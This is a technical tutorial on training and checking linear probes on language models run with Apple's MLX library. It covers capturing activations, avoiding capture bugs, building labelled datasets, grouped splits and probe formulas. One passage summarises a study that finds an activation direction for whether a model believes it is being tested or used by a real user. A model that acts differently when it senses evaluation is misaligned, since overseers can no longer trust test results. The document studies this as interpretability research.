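# Linear probes on MLX language models on Apple Silicon: how to train them, check them and read the results

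## What a probe is, and what it means to run one on a Mac

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether they carry some piece of information about the input. With a language model, that might be whether a noun is singular, whether a film review is favourable, or whether a request asks for something dangerous. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Probing belongs to interpretability, the part of machine learning that studies how trained networks work inside, and it is among the methods there that need the least computation. The classifier often trains in seconds, and most of the computation goes into running the language model itself. A recent Mac can run models with several billion parameters (learned numbers, also called weights), thanks to the memory its CPU and GPU share and to MLX, Apple's software library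 for this kind of arithmetic.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,072 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part throws the old vector away. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

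h ← h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each part. Every layer takes the running vector h as input and adds to it, and this vector is called the **residual stream**. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

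A **hidden activation** is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. In this report it usually means the residual stream just after that layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, a 20-token sentence produces 28 × 20 = 560 of these vectors, or about 1.7 million numbers, none of them labeled. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the first word of a review cannot reveal the verdict in its last line. Training a probe therefore requires choosing a readout position, which is either the token whose activation is given to the probe or the group of tokens whose activations are averaged first.

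### The probe itself

A **linear probe** scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant:

s = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight per coordinate and b is the constant. A score above zero counts as "yes", and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. For example, with three coordinates instead of 3,072, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.69. Training adjusts w and b so that as many labelled examples as possible get the right scores. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B has 3,073 adjustable numbers, compared with about three billion in the model.

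Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. This is a severe restriction, since a weighted sum cannot express "one or the other but not both", for example. Researchers accept it because a more flexible classifier might compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, so its success would reveal less about the model.

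The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a separate classifier to each layer of several image networks. Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, which don't influence what they measure. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has a row of weights for each class. With two classes, the result depends only on the difference between the two rows, so the formula reduces to w·h + b followed by the logistic function. They also pointed out that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, so a bad score is unlikely to be due to an unlucky run.

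One of the networks Alain and Bengio probed was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories and whose layers, like a transformer's, add a correction to their input. Probes on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error rate fell at almost every layer, reaching 31% after the last of the sixteen residual layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so it can't add information about the picture, but it can rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion stored as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the displayed image, but a person can spot the lion quickly only in the image. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, not how much information is present.

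### MLX, mlx-lm and the memory of a Mac

**MLX** is an open-source library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, with tools for building and training neural networks. Apple's machine learning researchers released it in late 2023. Its Python commands closely follow those of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Apple's *MLX* page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection of Python software, lists "lazy" computation as a feature, which means that MLX puts off a calculation until something needs the result.

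A second package, mlx-lm, downloads language models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, and uses MLX to run or fine-tune them. According to PyPI's *MLX LM* page, it supports thousands of models, and its default is a compressed version of the same Llama 3.2 3B. It is useful for probing because loading a model in Python returns an ordinary MLX network whose parts can be inspected. At Apple's developer conference, an engineer printed a model's layers, its weights and the attention module of its first layer with a line of code each (Apple, 2025). A commercial chatbot behind a web interface returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no hidden activations to probe.

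Judging by their version numbers, neither MLX nor mlx-lm is finished. PyPI verified the files of MLX 0.32.4 on October 14, 2026 and those of mlx-lm 0.32.2 two days later. Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software, already pairs mlx-lm 0.32.2 with MLX 0.32.5. Anyone who records activations over several weeks should write down both versions. Homebrew also lists the eighteen commands that mlx-lm installs, which cover tasks such as generation, chat, conversion, fine-tuning and evaluation. None of their names suggests recording activations or fitting a probe. A researcher needs another library or their own code to do that. Apple now also publishes MLX builds for Windows and Linux, including a Linux build for NVIDIA's graphics processors.

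A computer's memory limits which models it can run. In most PCs, the processor (CPU) uses the main memory and the graphics card has its own, smaller memory, so data must move between them. Apple's own chips have **unified memory**, a single pool that the CPU and the graphics processor (GPU) both use directly. *Benchmarking On-Device Machine Learning on Apple Silicon with MLX* (Ajayi and Odunayo, 2025) lists less duplication and less delay as the aims of this design. For language models, the bigger benefit is that the GPU has more memory to hold the model. According to Engadget's *Is the Mac mini a good pick for local AI?*, a Mac mini with the M5 Pro chip offers up to 64 GB, while NVIDIA's RTX 5080 card has 16 GB.

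The graphics card is faster than the Mac as long as the model fits in the card's memory. Engadget cites about 185 tokens per second for the RTX 5080 and 67 for the Mac mini, both generating text with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. Ajayi and Odunayo also found the NVIDIA card faster on BERT-base, a much smaller and older language model, which took 23 milliseconds on an A10 and 38 on a laptop with the M2 Max.

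**Quantization** saves memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so MLX handles the weights in small groups (64 at a time in Apple's example) and keeps a scale and an offset for each group. It then approximates each weight as scale × q + offset, where q is a whole number from 0 to 15. The scale and offset take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight in a group of 64. Each weight therefore takes 4.5 bits instead of 16, a saving of about 3.6 times, close to the factor of 3.5 that Apple gave for a 4-bit model in its conference talk.

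Measured memory use follows the same pattern. In Apple's benchmarks on a 24 GB MacBook Pro, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes 17.46 GB at 16 bits and 5.61 GB at 4 bits. The 14-billion-parameter version takes 9.16 GB at 4 bits. FutureFive's *Apple unveils 14-inch MacBook Pro with M6 AI boost* (2026) reports that Apple sells the 14-inch MacBook Pro it introduced in October 2026 with 16 to 32 GB of memory. The smallest configuration can hold Qwen3-8B only in compressed form. The largest can also hold the 16-bit original, so its owner can compare the two. This comparison is useful because rounding the weights changes the activations a little, and a probe trained on the 4-bit model is primarily a probe of that version.

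Macs with more memory can run much larger models. Chip.pl's *Mac mini, Mac Studio i MacBook Pro w erze lokalnych LLM* (2026) describes a 16-inch MacBook Pro with 128 GB and estimates that a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters takes about 40 GB. Some models are still too large for a single Mac. According to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters, needs more than 1.6 TB at 16 bits and about 493 GB at 4 bits. With working memory added, even the 4-bit version is too large for a Mac Studio with 512 GB.

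Speed is less of an obstacle to probing than the usual comparisons suggest. Most of them measure text generation, which requires reading nearly the whole model from memory for every new token. Collecting activations for existing sentences requires no generation. The model processes all the tokens of a sentence in one forward pass (a single run from input to output), which benchmarks report as "time to first token". Apple measured under 10 seconds for a 4,096-token prompt on the M5 laptop with a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. At that rate, a thousand sentences of 20 tokens each would take less than a minute, though short sentences reach that rate only in well-packed batches. The advantage disappears when the study concerns the model's own answers, because the model must first generate them.

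### Two meanings of "probing"

A Mac owner who searches for a probing tool will soon find MLXLMProbe, which displays a model's internal activity, but its feature list doesn't mention a trained classifier. According to its PyPI page, it runs a prompt through an MLX model and shows the results in a browser window. It captures the initial token vectors, the hidden states after each layer, the activity of the feed-forward networks and the final logits. For mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many alternative feed-forward networks (experts) in each layer, it also shows which experts received each token. Other views show the probabilities the model assigned to alternative tokens and how similar its layers are to one another.

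A probe in the research sense is a classifier trained on labelled examples and evaluated by its error rate on examples not used in training. A display of activations has neither labels nor an error rate. For example, MLXLMProbe can plot token vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the vectors vary most and ignores labels. If a concept lies along a direction of small variation, this plot would not show it, though a probe could still separate the two classes almost perfectly. A display is useful for getting to know a model, and perhaps for guessing which layer to probe first.

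The tool's developer advertises "Universal MLX-LM Support" but adds on the same line "TESTED ONLY on GPT-OSS so far". GPT-OSS is a family of open-weight models from OpenAI with a mixture-of-experts design. The page lists six suggested models, including ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and only the GPT-OSS one is marked "TESTED". The tool may well work on the others, but a user would have to check.

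### Three claims

A researcher whose probe scores well might use the score to support any of three claims. The weakest is that the concept is *decodable*, meaning that a given kind of probe can predict it from the activations on examples outside its training set. A stronger claim is that the probe is *specific* to the concept and does not track something else that accompanies it in the data. The third is that the model *uses* the information, so that removing or changing it in the activations changes the model's output in the way one would expect from the concept. A high score on held-out examples supports only the first claim, and the other two each need their own evidence.

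Alain and Bengio found a clear case of probes decoding information that a network did not use. They fitted probes to the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, while its weights were still random. A probe on the raw image had an error rate of 8%, and probes on the random layers reduced this to 2%, although the network had not yet learned to use the information.

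An invented example shows how decodability, specificity and use differ. A researcher wants a probe for dangerous requests. She collects dangerous requests from a question forum and harmless ones from a list of instructions, so the dangerous ones end in a question mark and the harmless ones in a full stop. She trains the probe on the activation at the last token, and it correctly labels 99 of 100 new requests from the same two sources. By the usual definition, the concept is decodable. When she swaps the punctuation, the probe's labels swap too, so it fails on specificity because it was detecting question marks. She then removes the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs, and the model refuses the same requests as before, so the probe also fails on use. The model may still represent danger along another direction and act on it, because she tested only the direction her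 probe found.

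## Recording activations from an MLX model

Training a probe requires a table with one row per example, containing a label and the activation at the chosen layer and token. mlx-lm computes these activations every time it runs a prompt, but it returns only the logits. To record an activation, a researcher has to save a copy as it passes from one layer to the next. The code is short, but most mistakes in it raise no error. A vector from the wrong layer or token still has the right length, so a probe will train on it.

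### One prompt, from model to file

Llama 3.2 1B is a convenient model to practise on, with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The code below records its residual stream at the last token of a prompt using mlx-lens, a small library that Wenbin Wu of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published in 2026.

```python
import numpy as np
import mlx.core as mx
from mlx_lens import LensModel

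lens = LensModel("mlx-community/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-4bit")
ids = lens.tokenizer.encode("The capital of France is")

with lens.capture(layers=[8]) as cap:
    lens.forward(ids)

h = cap[8][0, -1].astype(mx.float32)    # first prompt, last token
mx.eval(h)                              # compute it now
np.save("prompt_0001.npy", np.array(h))
```

The tokenizer turns the prompt into six token numbers, one for each of the five words and one for a begin-of-text token it adds at position 0. mlx-lens records while the code inside the `with` block runs. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 8 is the ninth. Its output has the shape (1, 6, 2048), for one prompt, six tokens and 2,048 coordinates. The index `[0, -1]` selects the last token's coordinates.

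According to PyPI's *mlx-lens*, MLX models keep their layers in an ordinary Python list, so the library can replace a layer with a wrapper that calls the original. When the code block ends, mlx-lens puts the original layer back, even if an error interrupted the run. The same technique lets the library add a vector to a layer's output, and a capture at that layer includes the addition. The recorded vector is therefore the residual stream after the layer.

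mlxterp, a library by Sigurd Schacht of the COAI Research Institute, wraps every module in the model instead of a single layer. COAI Research's *Architecture* prints the core of the wrapper. It calls the original module, stores the result in a dictionary under the module's name and returns the result unchanged. The user opens a "trace" with a prompt, which starts the forward pass at once, and then asks for `model.layers[8].output.save()`. Schacht (2026), in *Democratizing Mechanistic Interpretability*, puts the number of captured arrays at about 196 per forward pass for a typical transformer. They include the outputs of the attention and feed-forward networks and of the matrices inside them. Another library, mlux, also works by wrapping modules.

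For a probe on the residual stream, mlx-lens is the more direct of the two, while mlxterp is useful when the question concerns a part of a layer. Users of COAI Research's *mlxterp* should check which part they are recording, because its opening example saves the output of the attention module in layer 3 and of the feed-forward network in layer 8. Each layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, so someone who copies the example and changes only the prompt will train a probe on the outputs instead of the stream itself.

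### Lazy evaluation and the conversion to NumPy

MLX is lazy, so a captured activation may not have been computed yet. According to MLX's *Lazy Evaluation*, the library records each operation in a graph and carries it out only when the program calls `eval` or needs the values, for example to print an array, save it, convert it to NumPy or use a single value in an `if` statement. The explicit `mx.eval(h)` in the code above is redundant, because the next line would trigger the computation anyway. It is still a good habit, since it fixes when the computation happens.

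Lazy evaluation can save work here. The script never uses the logits, so MLX doesn't compute layers 9 to 15 unless the library itself evaluates the logits. But a script that appends 2,000 lazy activations to a list finishes the loop without running any forward passes, then has to run them all at the end with 2,000 graphs in memory. The MLX documentation recommends evaluating once per iteration of the outer loop, and says that anything from a few tens to many thousands of operations per evaluation is acceptable. Evaluating after each prompt or batch follows this advice. Timing a forward pass also requires evaluating before stopping the clock, because otherwise the measurement covers only the building of the graph.

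COAI Research's accounts differ on whether mlxterp's `.save()` triggers the computation. Schacht writes that it keeps a reference to an array that MLX has yet to compute, while COAI Research says that saving materializes the array. The published code supports Schacht because `.save()` contains no call to `eval`, so users should call `eval` themselves. The published wrapper also stores every module's output, whether or not the user saves it. A script that keeps its trace objects therefore keeps references to about 196 arrays per prompt, so it should copy out the vectors it needs and drop the rest.

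Activations often also need to be converted to a different number format before NumPy can save them. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit float but only about two to three significant decimal digits. NumPy does not support bfloat16, and MLX's *Conversion to NumPy and Other Frameworks* advises converting to float32 or float16 first. Without this conversion, Python stops with an error about "item size" that does not mention bfloat16. Quantized models can need the conversion too, because a 4-bit model stores its weights in 4 bits but computes its activations in a wider format. Float32 is the safer choice because it represents every bfloat16 value exactly. Float16 takes half the space, but its largest value is 65,504, and anything above that becomes infinite.

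NumPy normally copies the data. It can also create a view that shares memory with the MLX array, but writing to the view then changes the original, and a recording script has little to gain from sharing memory. The MLX documentation recommends converting activations to NumPy before moving them into PyTorch, because direct conversion is experimental and can fail for multidimensional arrays.

### How far "any model" goes

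COAI Research advertises that mlxterp "Works with ANY MLX model". The claim relies on each MLX module being a kind of Python dictionary that contains further modules, so a program can walk through the whole tree and wrap whatever it finds. However, the library uses names to identify what each module is for. COAI Research's *mlxterp API Documentation* gives `layers` as the default name for the list of layers, while models in the style of GPT-2 call it `h`. To find the table of token vectors, the final normalisation and the output head (the matrix that produces the logits), mlxterp tries five names for each. If a model uses other names, the user has to supply a path. Failing to find a module is usually harmless, because Python reports a missing attribute and stops.

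Recording is more error-prone when a layer returns more than one value. In MLX's *llama inference*, an example implementation, each layer returns both the residual stream and a cache of earlier attention results. A wrapper that stores this output unchanged therefore stores a pair, and the user has to take the first item. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that many interpretability experiments in PyTorch developed silent bugs when version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a tuple to a single array. Code written for the old version used `output[0]` to get the whole batch's activations from the tuple. When the output is an array, the same code returns only the first prompt's activations, which have the right width, and it raises no error.

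Some models read settings from their layers during the forward pass, such as whether a layer attends to all the earlier text or only a recent window. A wrapper also has to pass these requests on to the layer it replaces, or the run fails.

In mixture-of-experts models, each layer still outputs one vector per token, so probes on the residual stream work as usual. Recording single experts is harder because mlx-lm stacks the weights of all experts in one array, so there is no separate module for each expert that a library could wrap. COAI Research's *Examples* includes a run on a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, but it treats the feed-forward part of each layer as one block. Studying single experts would require code for that model family.

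Attention patterns are harder to get, but a probe on the residual stream doesn't need them. A pattern is a table of the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones. Fast implementations compute and apply these weights in a single GPU operation without forming the table as an array, so no module outputs it. For PyTorch models, Dumas makes users switch to a slower form of attention to get the pattern, and even then the feature depends on variable names in the model's code. An MLX library has to replace that single operation or recompute the weights.

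nnterp, the PyTorch library that Dumas built to give different models the same names, runs a set of checks whenever it loads a model. It tests whether the arrays have the expected shapes, whether attention weights sum to 1, whether changing an activation changes the output, and whether skipping layers preserves the rule that tokens see only what came before. These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and not guarantees, but the first and third take only a few lines to reproduce in MLX.

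### Choices that change the data

Two correct captures of the same prompt can record different vectors, depending on choices that may seem minor. A researcher should make these choices and write them down before the first run, because a probe trained on one kind of vector may fail on another.

**Before or after normalisation.** In Llama models, the rescaling step before each part of a layer is an operation called RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root of the mean of its squared coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight g:

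RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. With g = 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13), because normalisation removes a vector's length and keeps its direction. In MLX's Llama code, the attention module receives the normalised copy, but the layer adds the module's output to the original vector. A layer's output is therefore the vector before the next normalisation. A probe can use either version. The raw vector holds everything later layers receive, but its length can vary a great deal between tokens and layers. The normalised vector is closer to what the next module works with. Because normalisation scales each vector according to its own length, probe weights trained on one version cannot be reused on the other.

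**The chat template.** Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark who is speaking, and a chat template adds these tokens to a prompt. A request often ends in a full stop or a question mark, but once the template adds its opening for the model's reply, every prompt ends in the same token. This would have helped a little with the question-mark detector in the invented example about dangerous requests, though attention can still carry information about the punctuation forward to that token.

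If a script applies the chat template to produce text and then tokenizes that text in the usual way, the tokenizer may add a second begin-of-text token. The Llama 3.2 template also inserts the current date into the conversation. If a researcher records the positive examples on one day and the negative ones on the next, the probe can use the date to tell them apart instead of the concept. Passing a fixed date to the template prevents this.

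All rows in a batch must have the same length, so shorter prompts need padding tokens. With padding on the left, index −1 is the last real token of every prompt, but the real tokens can attend to the padding before them unless a mask hides it. In a 2024 GitHub discussion about batch generation for MLX, a reviewer asked how causal models would handle the left padding in the proposed code. Padding on the right is simpler for recording because real tokens can't attend to padding that comes after them, provided the script looks up the position of each prompt's last real token. Index −1 would point to padding for every prompt but the longest.

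mlxterp's function for collecting activations takes the last token by default, and COAI Research does not mention padding in its description. An example in COAI Research's collection passes in three prompts of different lengths and prints only the shape of the result, which would be the same if two of the three rows came from filler. To find out, a user can run a short prompt alone and again next to a long one. The two vectors should agree up to small rounding differences. Running one prompt at a time, or grouping prompts of equal length, avoids the problem altogether.

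The last token is the usual position for probing a property of the whole text, because its activation can depend on the entire prompt. For a property of one word, that word's token is a better choice. COAI Research finds "France" in "The capital of France is" by decoding the tokens one by one until the name appears. Tokenizers split long or rare words into several tokens. The last of these is the better one to use, because activations at the earlier tokens don't depend on the end of the word.

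Averaging activations over tokens smooths out differences between positions, but the average should exclude position 0. No tokens precede the begin-of-text token, so its activation is the same vector v for every prompt, and in many models v has a much larger norm than the other activations. It contributes v/n to an average over n tokens. If one coordinate of v is 600, it adds 100 to the average for a 6-token prompt and 50 for a 12-token prompt, so a probe can use that coordinate to detect prompt length. If the dangerous requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, the probe could score well from length alone. The average should also exclude padding and template markers.

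Activations recorded on the prompt show what a probe can detect before the model generates any text. Activations recorded on the answer also reflect the words in the answer. For example, a refusal probe trained on activations from the model's replies may learn to detect the word "sorry", which a text search could also do.

Recording activations during generation is awkward because the model makes a separate forward pass for each new token, and a simple recorder keeps only the latest pass. It is easier to generate the answer first, save its token IDs, and then run the prompt and answer together in one pass. The script should reuse the saved IDs because tokenizing the text again can split it differently. If a model writes out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning tokens need their own label. The display tool MLXLMProbe separates system, user, reasoning and response tokens in its plots,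 according to PyPI.

### How much to store

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes. For Llama 3.2 1B, one position at every layer comes to

16 layers × 2,048 numbers × 4 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or about 131 KB per prompt. For 2,000 prompts that makes 262 MB, which any Mac can hold in memory. If each prompt has 128 tokens and the researcher keeps them all, the total rises to 33.6 GB. The 4-bit model itself takes only about 0.7 GB. The recordings would no longer fit into the memory of a 32 GB laptop, and a probe would have to read them from disk in portions.

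It is therefore best to compute averages and select positions during the run, before saving. Storing the numbers in 16 bits halves these sizes, and keeping one layer instead of sixteen reduces the 262 MB to about 16 MB. Keeping every layer is still better when saving a single position, because the best layer for a concept is rarely known in advance and a second run can be slow. A 32-token forward pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B at 16 bits takes about 2.5 seconds on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip, according to PyPI. At that speed, 2,000 prompts take about 83 minutes.

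Capturing everything inside the layers takes even more memory. Schacht estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters produces 2 to 4 GB of intermediate activations per forward pass. The layer outputs alone take about 0.54 GB at 16 bits for 2,048 tokens in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

### Checking the capture

You can quickly test the recorded activations at the last layer, where applying the final normalisation and the output head should give exactly the logits that the model returns. mlxterp's "logit lens" function can apply the same two steps to any layer and list the most likely tokens. At the last layer, this list should match the model's own. If it doesn't, the recorded vector may come from the wrong module, or it may already have gone through the final normalisation.

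You can test a recording from a middle layer by continuing the forward pass from it. For example, you can record the output of layer 8 at all six positions of "The capital of France is", then run "The capital of Germany is" and replace the whole output of layer 8 with the recording. mlxterp's `replace_with` function can do this. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens. Layers 9 and up then receive nothing from the second prompt, so the logits should match those of the first, and the top prediction should be "Paris", not "Berlin".

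Putting the recording into a second prompt is a better test than putting it back into its own. If the script had captured the attention module's output by mistake, restoring it in the same place in its own prompt would still reproduce the original logits. A second prompt reveals the mistake because the rest of the Germany prompt's residual stream remains after the replacement. Vectors saved as float32 should be converted back to the model's own format before the test, or the later layers will round differently. A few architectures send token vectors directly to later layers, and they can fail the test even when the capture is correct.

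You can check that the script records the right positions by running two prompts that differ only in their last word. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the two runs should match at every position before that word. If they differ by more than rounding error, the script is mixing up positions or the model isn't applying its causal mask.

None of these tests would detect that the MLX version of a model computes something slightly different from the original. Schacht lists this as a limitation of MLX, since converted models may react differently from their counterparts. One way to check is to run the same prompt through MLX and PyTorch with the same weights and compare the vectors. Both runs should use the unquantized model and the same token IDs, because a difference in tokenizer settings can look like an error in the model. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with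 the token vectors before the first layer, so the output of layer 8 is entry 9 in the list. For Llama models, the last entry has already been normalised and will not match the raw output of the last layer.

The MLX and PyTorch vectors can be compared for each token by dividing the length of their difference by the length of one of them. The result will not be zero, because bfloat16 rounds by up to 0.4% and the two libraries add numbers in different orders. Running both in float32 should bring it much closer to zero. Layer 8 in MLX, for example, should be far closer to layer 8 in PyTorch than to layer 7 or 9. If one of those neighbours fits better, the script is off by one layer. The PyPI page for mlx-lens reports a looser comparison, in which the best strengths for adding a vector on a Mac and on NVIDIA hardware correlated at 0.88. This is some evidence that the two setups behave alike, but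 such a comparison could miss a capture from the wrong layer.

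## Building the dataset and training the probe

A probe learns whatever best separates the examples labeled 1 from those labeled 0. The recording script supplies the activations, but the researcher has to decide what the labels mean, collect the examples and hold some out for testing. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss because they often raise the probe's score.

### Defining the label

Everyday words often cover more than one concept. Someone who shoots at a target and hits a passer-by intended to shoot but not to injure anyone, so the case could be labelled 1 or 0 for intention. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probes language models for five factors in judgments of responsibility and blame: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, obligation and controllability (the practical ability to prevent the outcome). It counts an act as intentional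 if the person did it deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result. In one of its stories, a general orders a strike on an abandoned building without knowing that workers are cleaning inside. By these definitions he would get a 1 for intention and a 0 for foreknowledge.

A label also needs a value for cases that the text leaves open. If a story doesn't reveal whether someone could have foreseen the harm, Yu and colleagues mark foreknowledge as unspecified and leave the example out when they train that probe, though they can still use it to train the intention probe. Marking foreknowledge as 0 would mix people who did not know with people whose knowledge the story never mentions, and the probe might partly learn whether a text discusses knowledge.

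People also disagree about labels. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts rate responsibility and blame for 8,800 questions, and kept the 7,639 on which both gave the same answer. Such filtering removes careless ratings, but it probably removes the hardest cases too. Researchers who filter should report how many examples they removed, since the probe's score applies only to the rest.

### Collecting examples and building pairs

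Both classes should come from the same sources. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied whether a model should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Its "speak" examples came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the "silent" ones came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two kinds of text apart. When Mendi and Bent compared examples only within one family of scenarios, the probe's score before the model began reasoning fell close to that of a text-only baseline, a classifier given the words but no activations.

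The examples should also resemble the text the researcher plans to use the probe on. Mendi and Bent trained one probe on three-line extracts, and it performed near chance on complete conversations.

Matched pairs give tighter control. The two texts in a pair differ only in the concept, so topic, length and format are the same in both classes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs to find a direction for whether a model is in a test or in ordinary use. One prompt in a pair begins "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the second prompt's activation from the first's in each pair and averaged the 16 differences, which gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other. The estimate is less noisy because the texts are matched, so whatever the two share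 cancels out.

However, the difference may reflect the particular words that were swapped. Heidari and colleagues therefore tested their direction on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Only MASK was a new source, absent from both the pairs and the calibration data, because the calibration data also included WildChat.

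### Splitting by scenario

People usually test a classifier by shuffling the examples and setting aside perhaps 30% of them, but this is unreliable if the dataset contains near-copies. For example, Yu and colleagues built 64 stories in which a car hits a cyclist during a driving test. The names, the wording and the labels for intention and foreknowledge vary, while the other three factors are fixed. A random split would put about 45 of these stories in the training set and 19 in the test set. The probe could then learn which details of the driving-test story go with which label, which wouldn't help it with stories about anything else.

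Yu and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole types of scenario. Their 472 invented stories fall into eight types, such as a food allergy, a drowning and a military strike. In each of eight rounds, they trained the probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. The company stories have three versions (colleagues, a supervisor and an intern, and a chain of command), which they kept in the same group. Because the stories exist in both Chinese and English, they trained separate probes for each language to keep translations of test stories out of the training set.

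For other datasets, the group might be the template, source document or question that several examples share. The two members of a matched pair always belong in the same group. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the topic will give the test sentence its partner's label, which is always wrong. Leakage between the sets can therefore push a score below chance as well as above it.

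A grouped split protects only against shortcuts confined to one group. In the stories about interns, students and children, the supervisor or parent always has a duty to prevent harm. A probe for obligation could learn to detect supervisors in the laboratory stories and still do well on the company stories. To prevent this, the dataset needs stories with supervisors who don't have the duty, or with people who have the duty but aren't supervisors.

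Yu and colleagues also used 864 stories based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They split these at random into ten parts, which is easier to defend because the posts describe separate conflicts. In their main plots, scores for intention and obligation approach 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen3 models they probed. But these plots combine predictions for the invented and real stories in both languages, so the scores don't measure how well the probes did on unseen scenario types alone.

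### Three formulas for the weights

The most common method is **logistic regression**. With p as the logistic function of the score w·h + b, training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ β(y) · [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training examples, each with a label y of 0 or 1. The term in square brackets penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The factor β(y) gives more weight to examples of the rarer class, and is 1 for both classes if they are equally common. The last term is the L2 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

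A simpler method is the **difference-in-means direction**:

w = Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes. This probe needs no optimisation, so a few lines of NumPy are enough. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls it a mass-mean probe and reports that it separates true statements from false ones about as accurately as logistic regression.

The difference in means takes no account of how the activations vary within each class. Multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ corrects for this:

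w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

To estimate Σ, a researcher subtracts the class mean from each activation, then computes the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. The method is called linear discriminant analysis. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

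With real activations, the inverse usually does not exist. For Llama 3.2 1B, with its 2,048 coordinates, Σ contains about 2.1 million different numbers. An estimate from 400 examples has a rank of at most 398, which means that it assigns zero variance to most directions. The remedy is to add a constant γ to every entry on the diagonal:

w = (Σ + γI)⁻¹Δμ

A very large γ gives the difference in means, and a smaller one applies more of the correction. Sadeghi and Becker express γ as a multiple of the average variance per coordinate, because this variance was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. The same raw γ would be enormous for the Llama model and negligible for the Gemma model.

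The Python package *lmprobe Language Model Probe Library* offers all three kinds of probe. It runs models through Hugging Face's software rather than MLX, but its `fit_from_activations` function accepts NumPy arrays, so it can train probes on activations recorded on a Mac with any tool.

### Why a large weight can be misleading

An example with two coordinates shows what the covariance correction does. Suppose two equally common classes have means that differ by Δμ = (1, 0), so the second coordinate has the same average in both. Within each class, both coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

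The difference-in-means probe uses only the first coordinate. The class means lie 1 apart, so each is 0.5 standard deviations from the threshold halfway between them. The coordinate is normally distributed, so it falls on the correct side about 69% of the time, which is the probe's accuracy.

For the corrected probe, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

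Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by (1, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means are still 1 apart along the score x₁ − 0.8x₂, because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. But the variance of the score falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 · 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. Each mean is now 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy rises to about 80%. The noise in the two coordinates is correlated, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes much of the noise in the first.

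| Direction | Value of γ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | very large | 69% |
| (1, −0.4) | 1 | 76% |
| (1, −0.8) | 0 | 80% |

The best probe therefore gives a large weight to x₂, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about the class. If you ranked the coordinates by weight to find where the model encodes the concept, x₂ would come close behind x₁.

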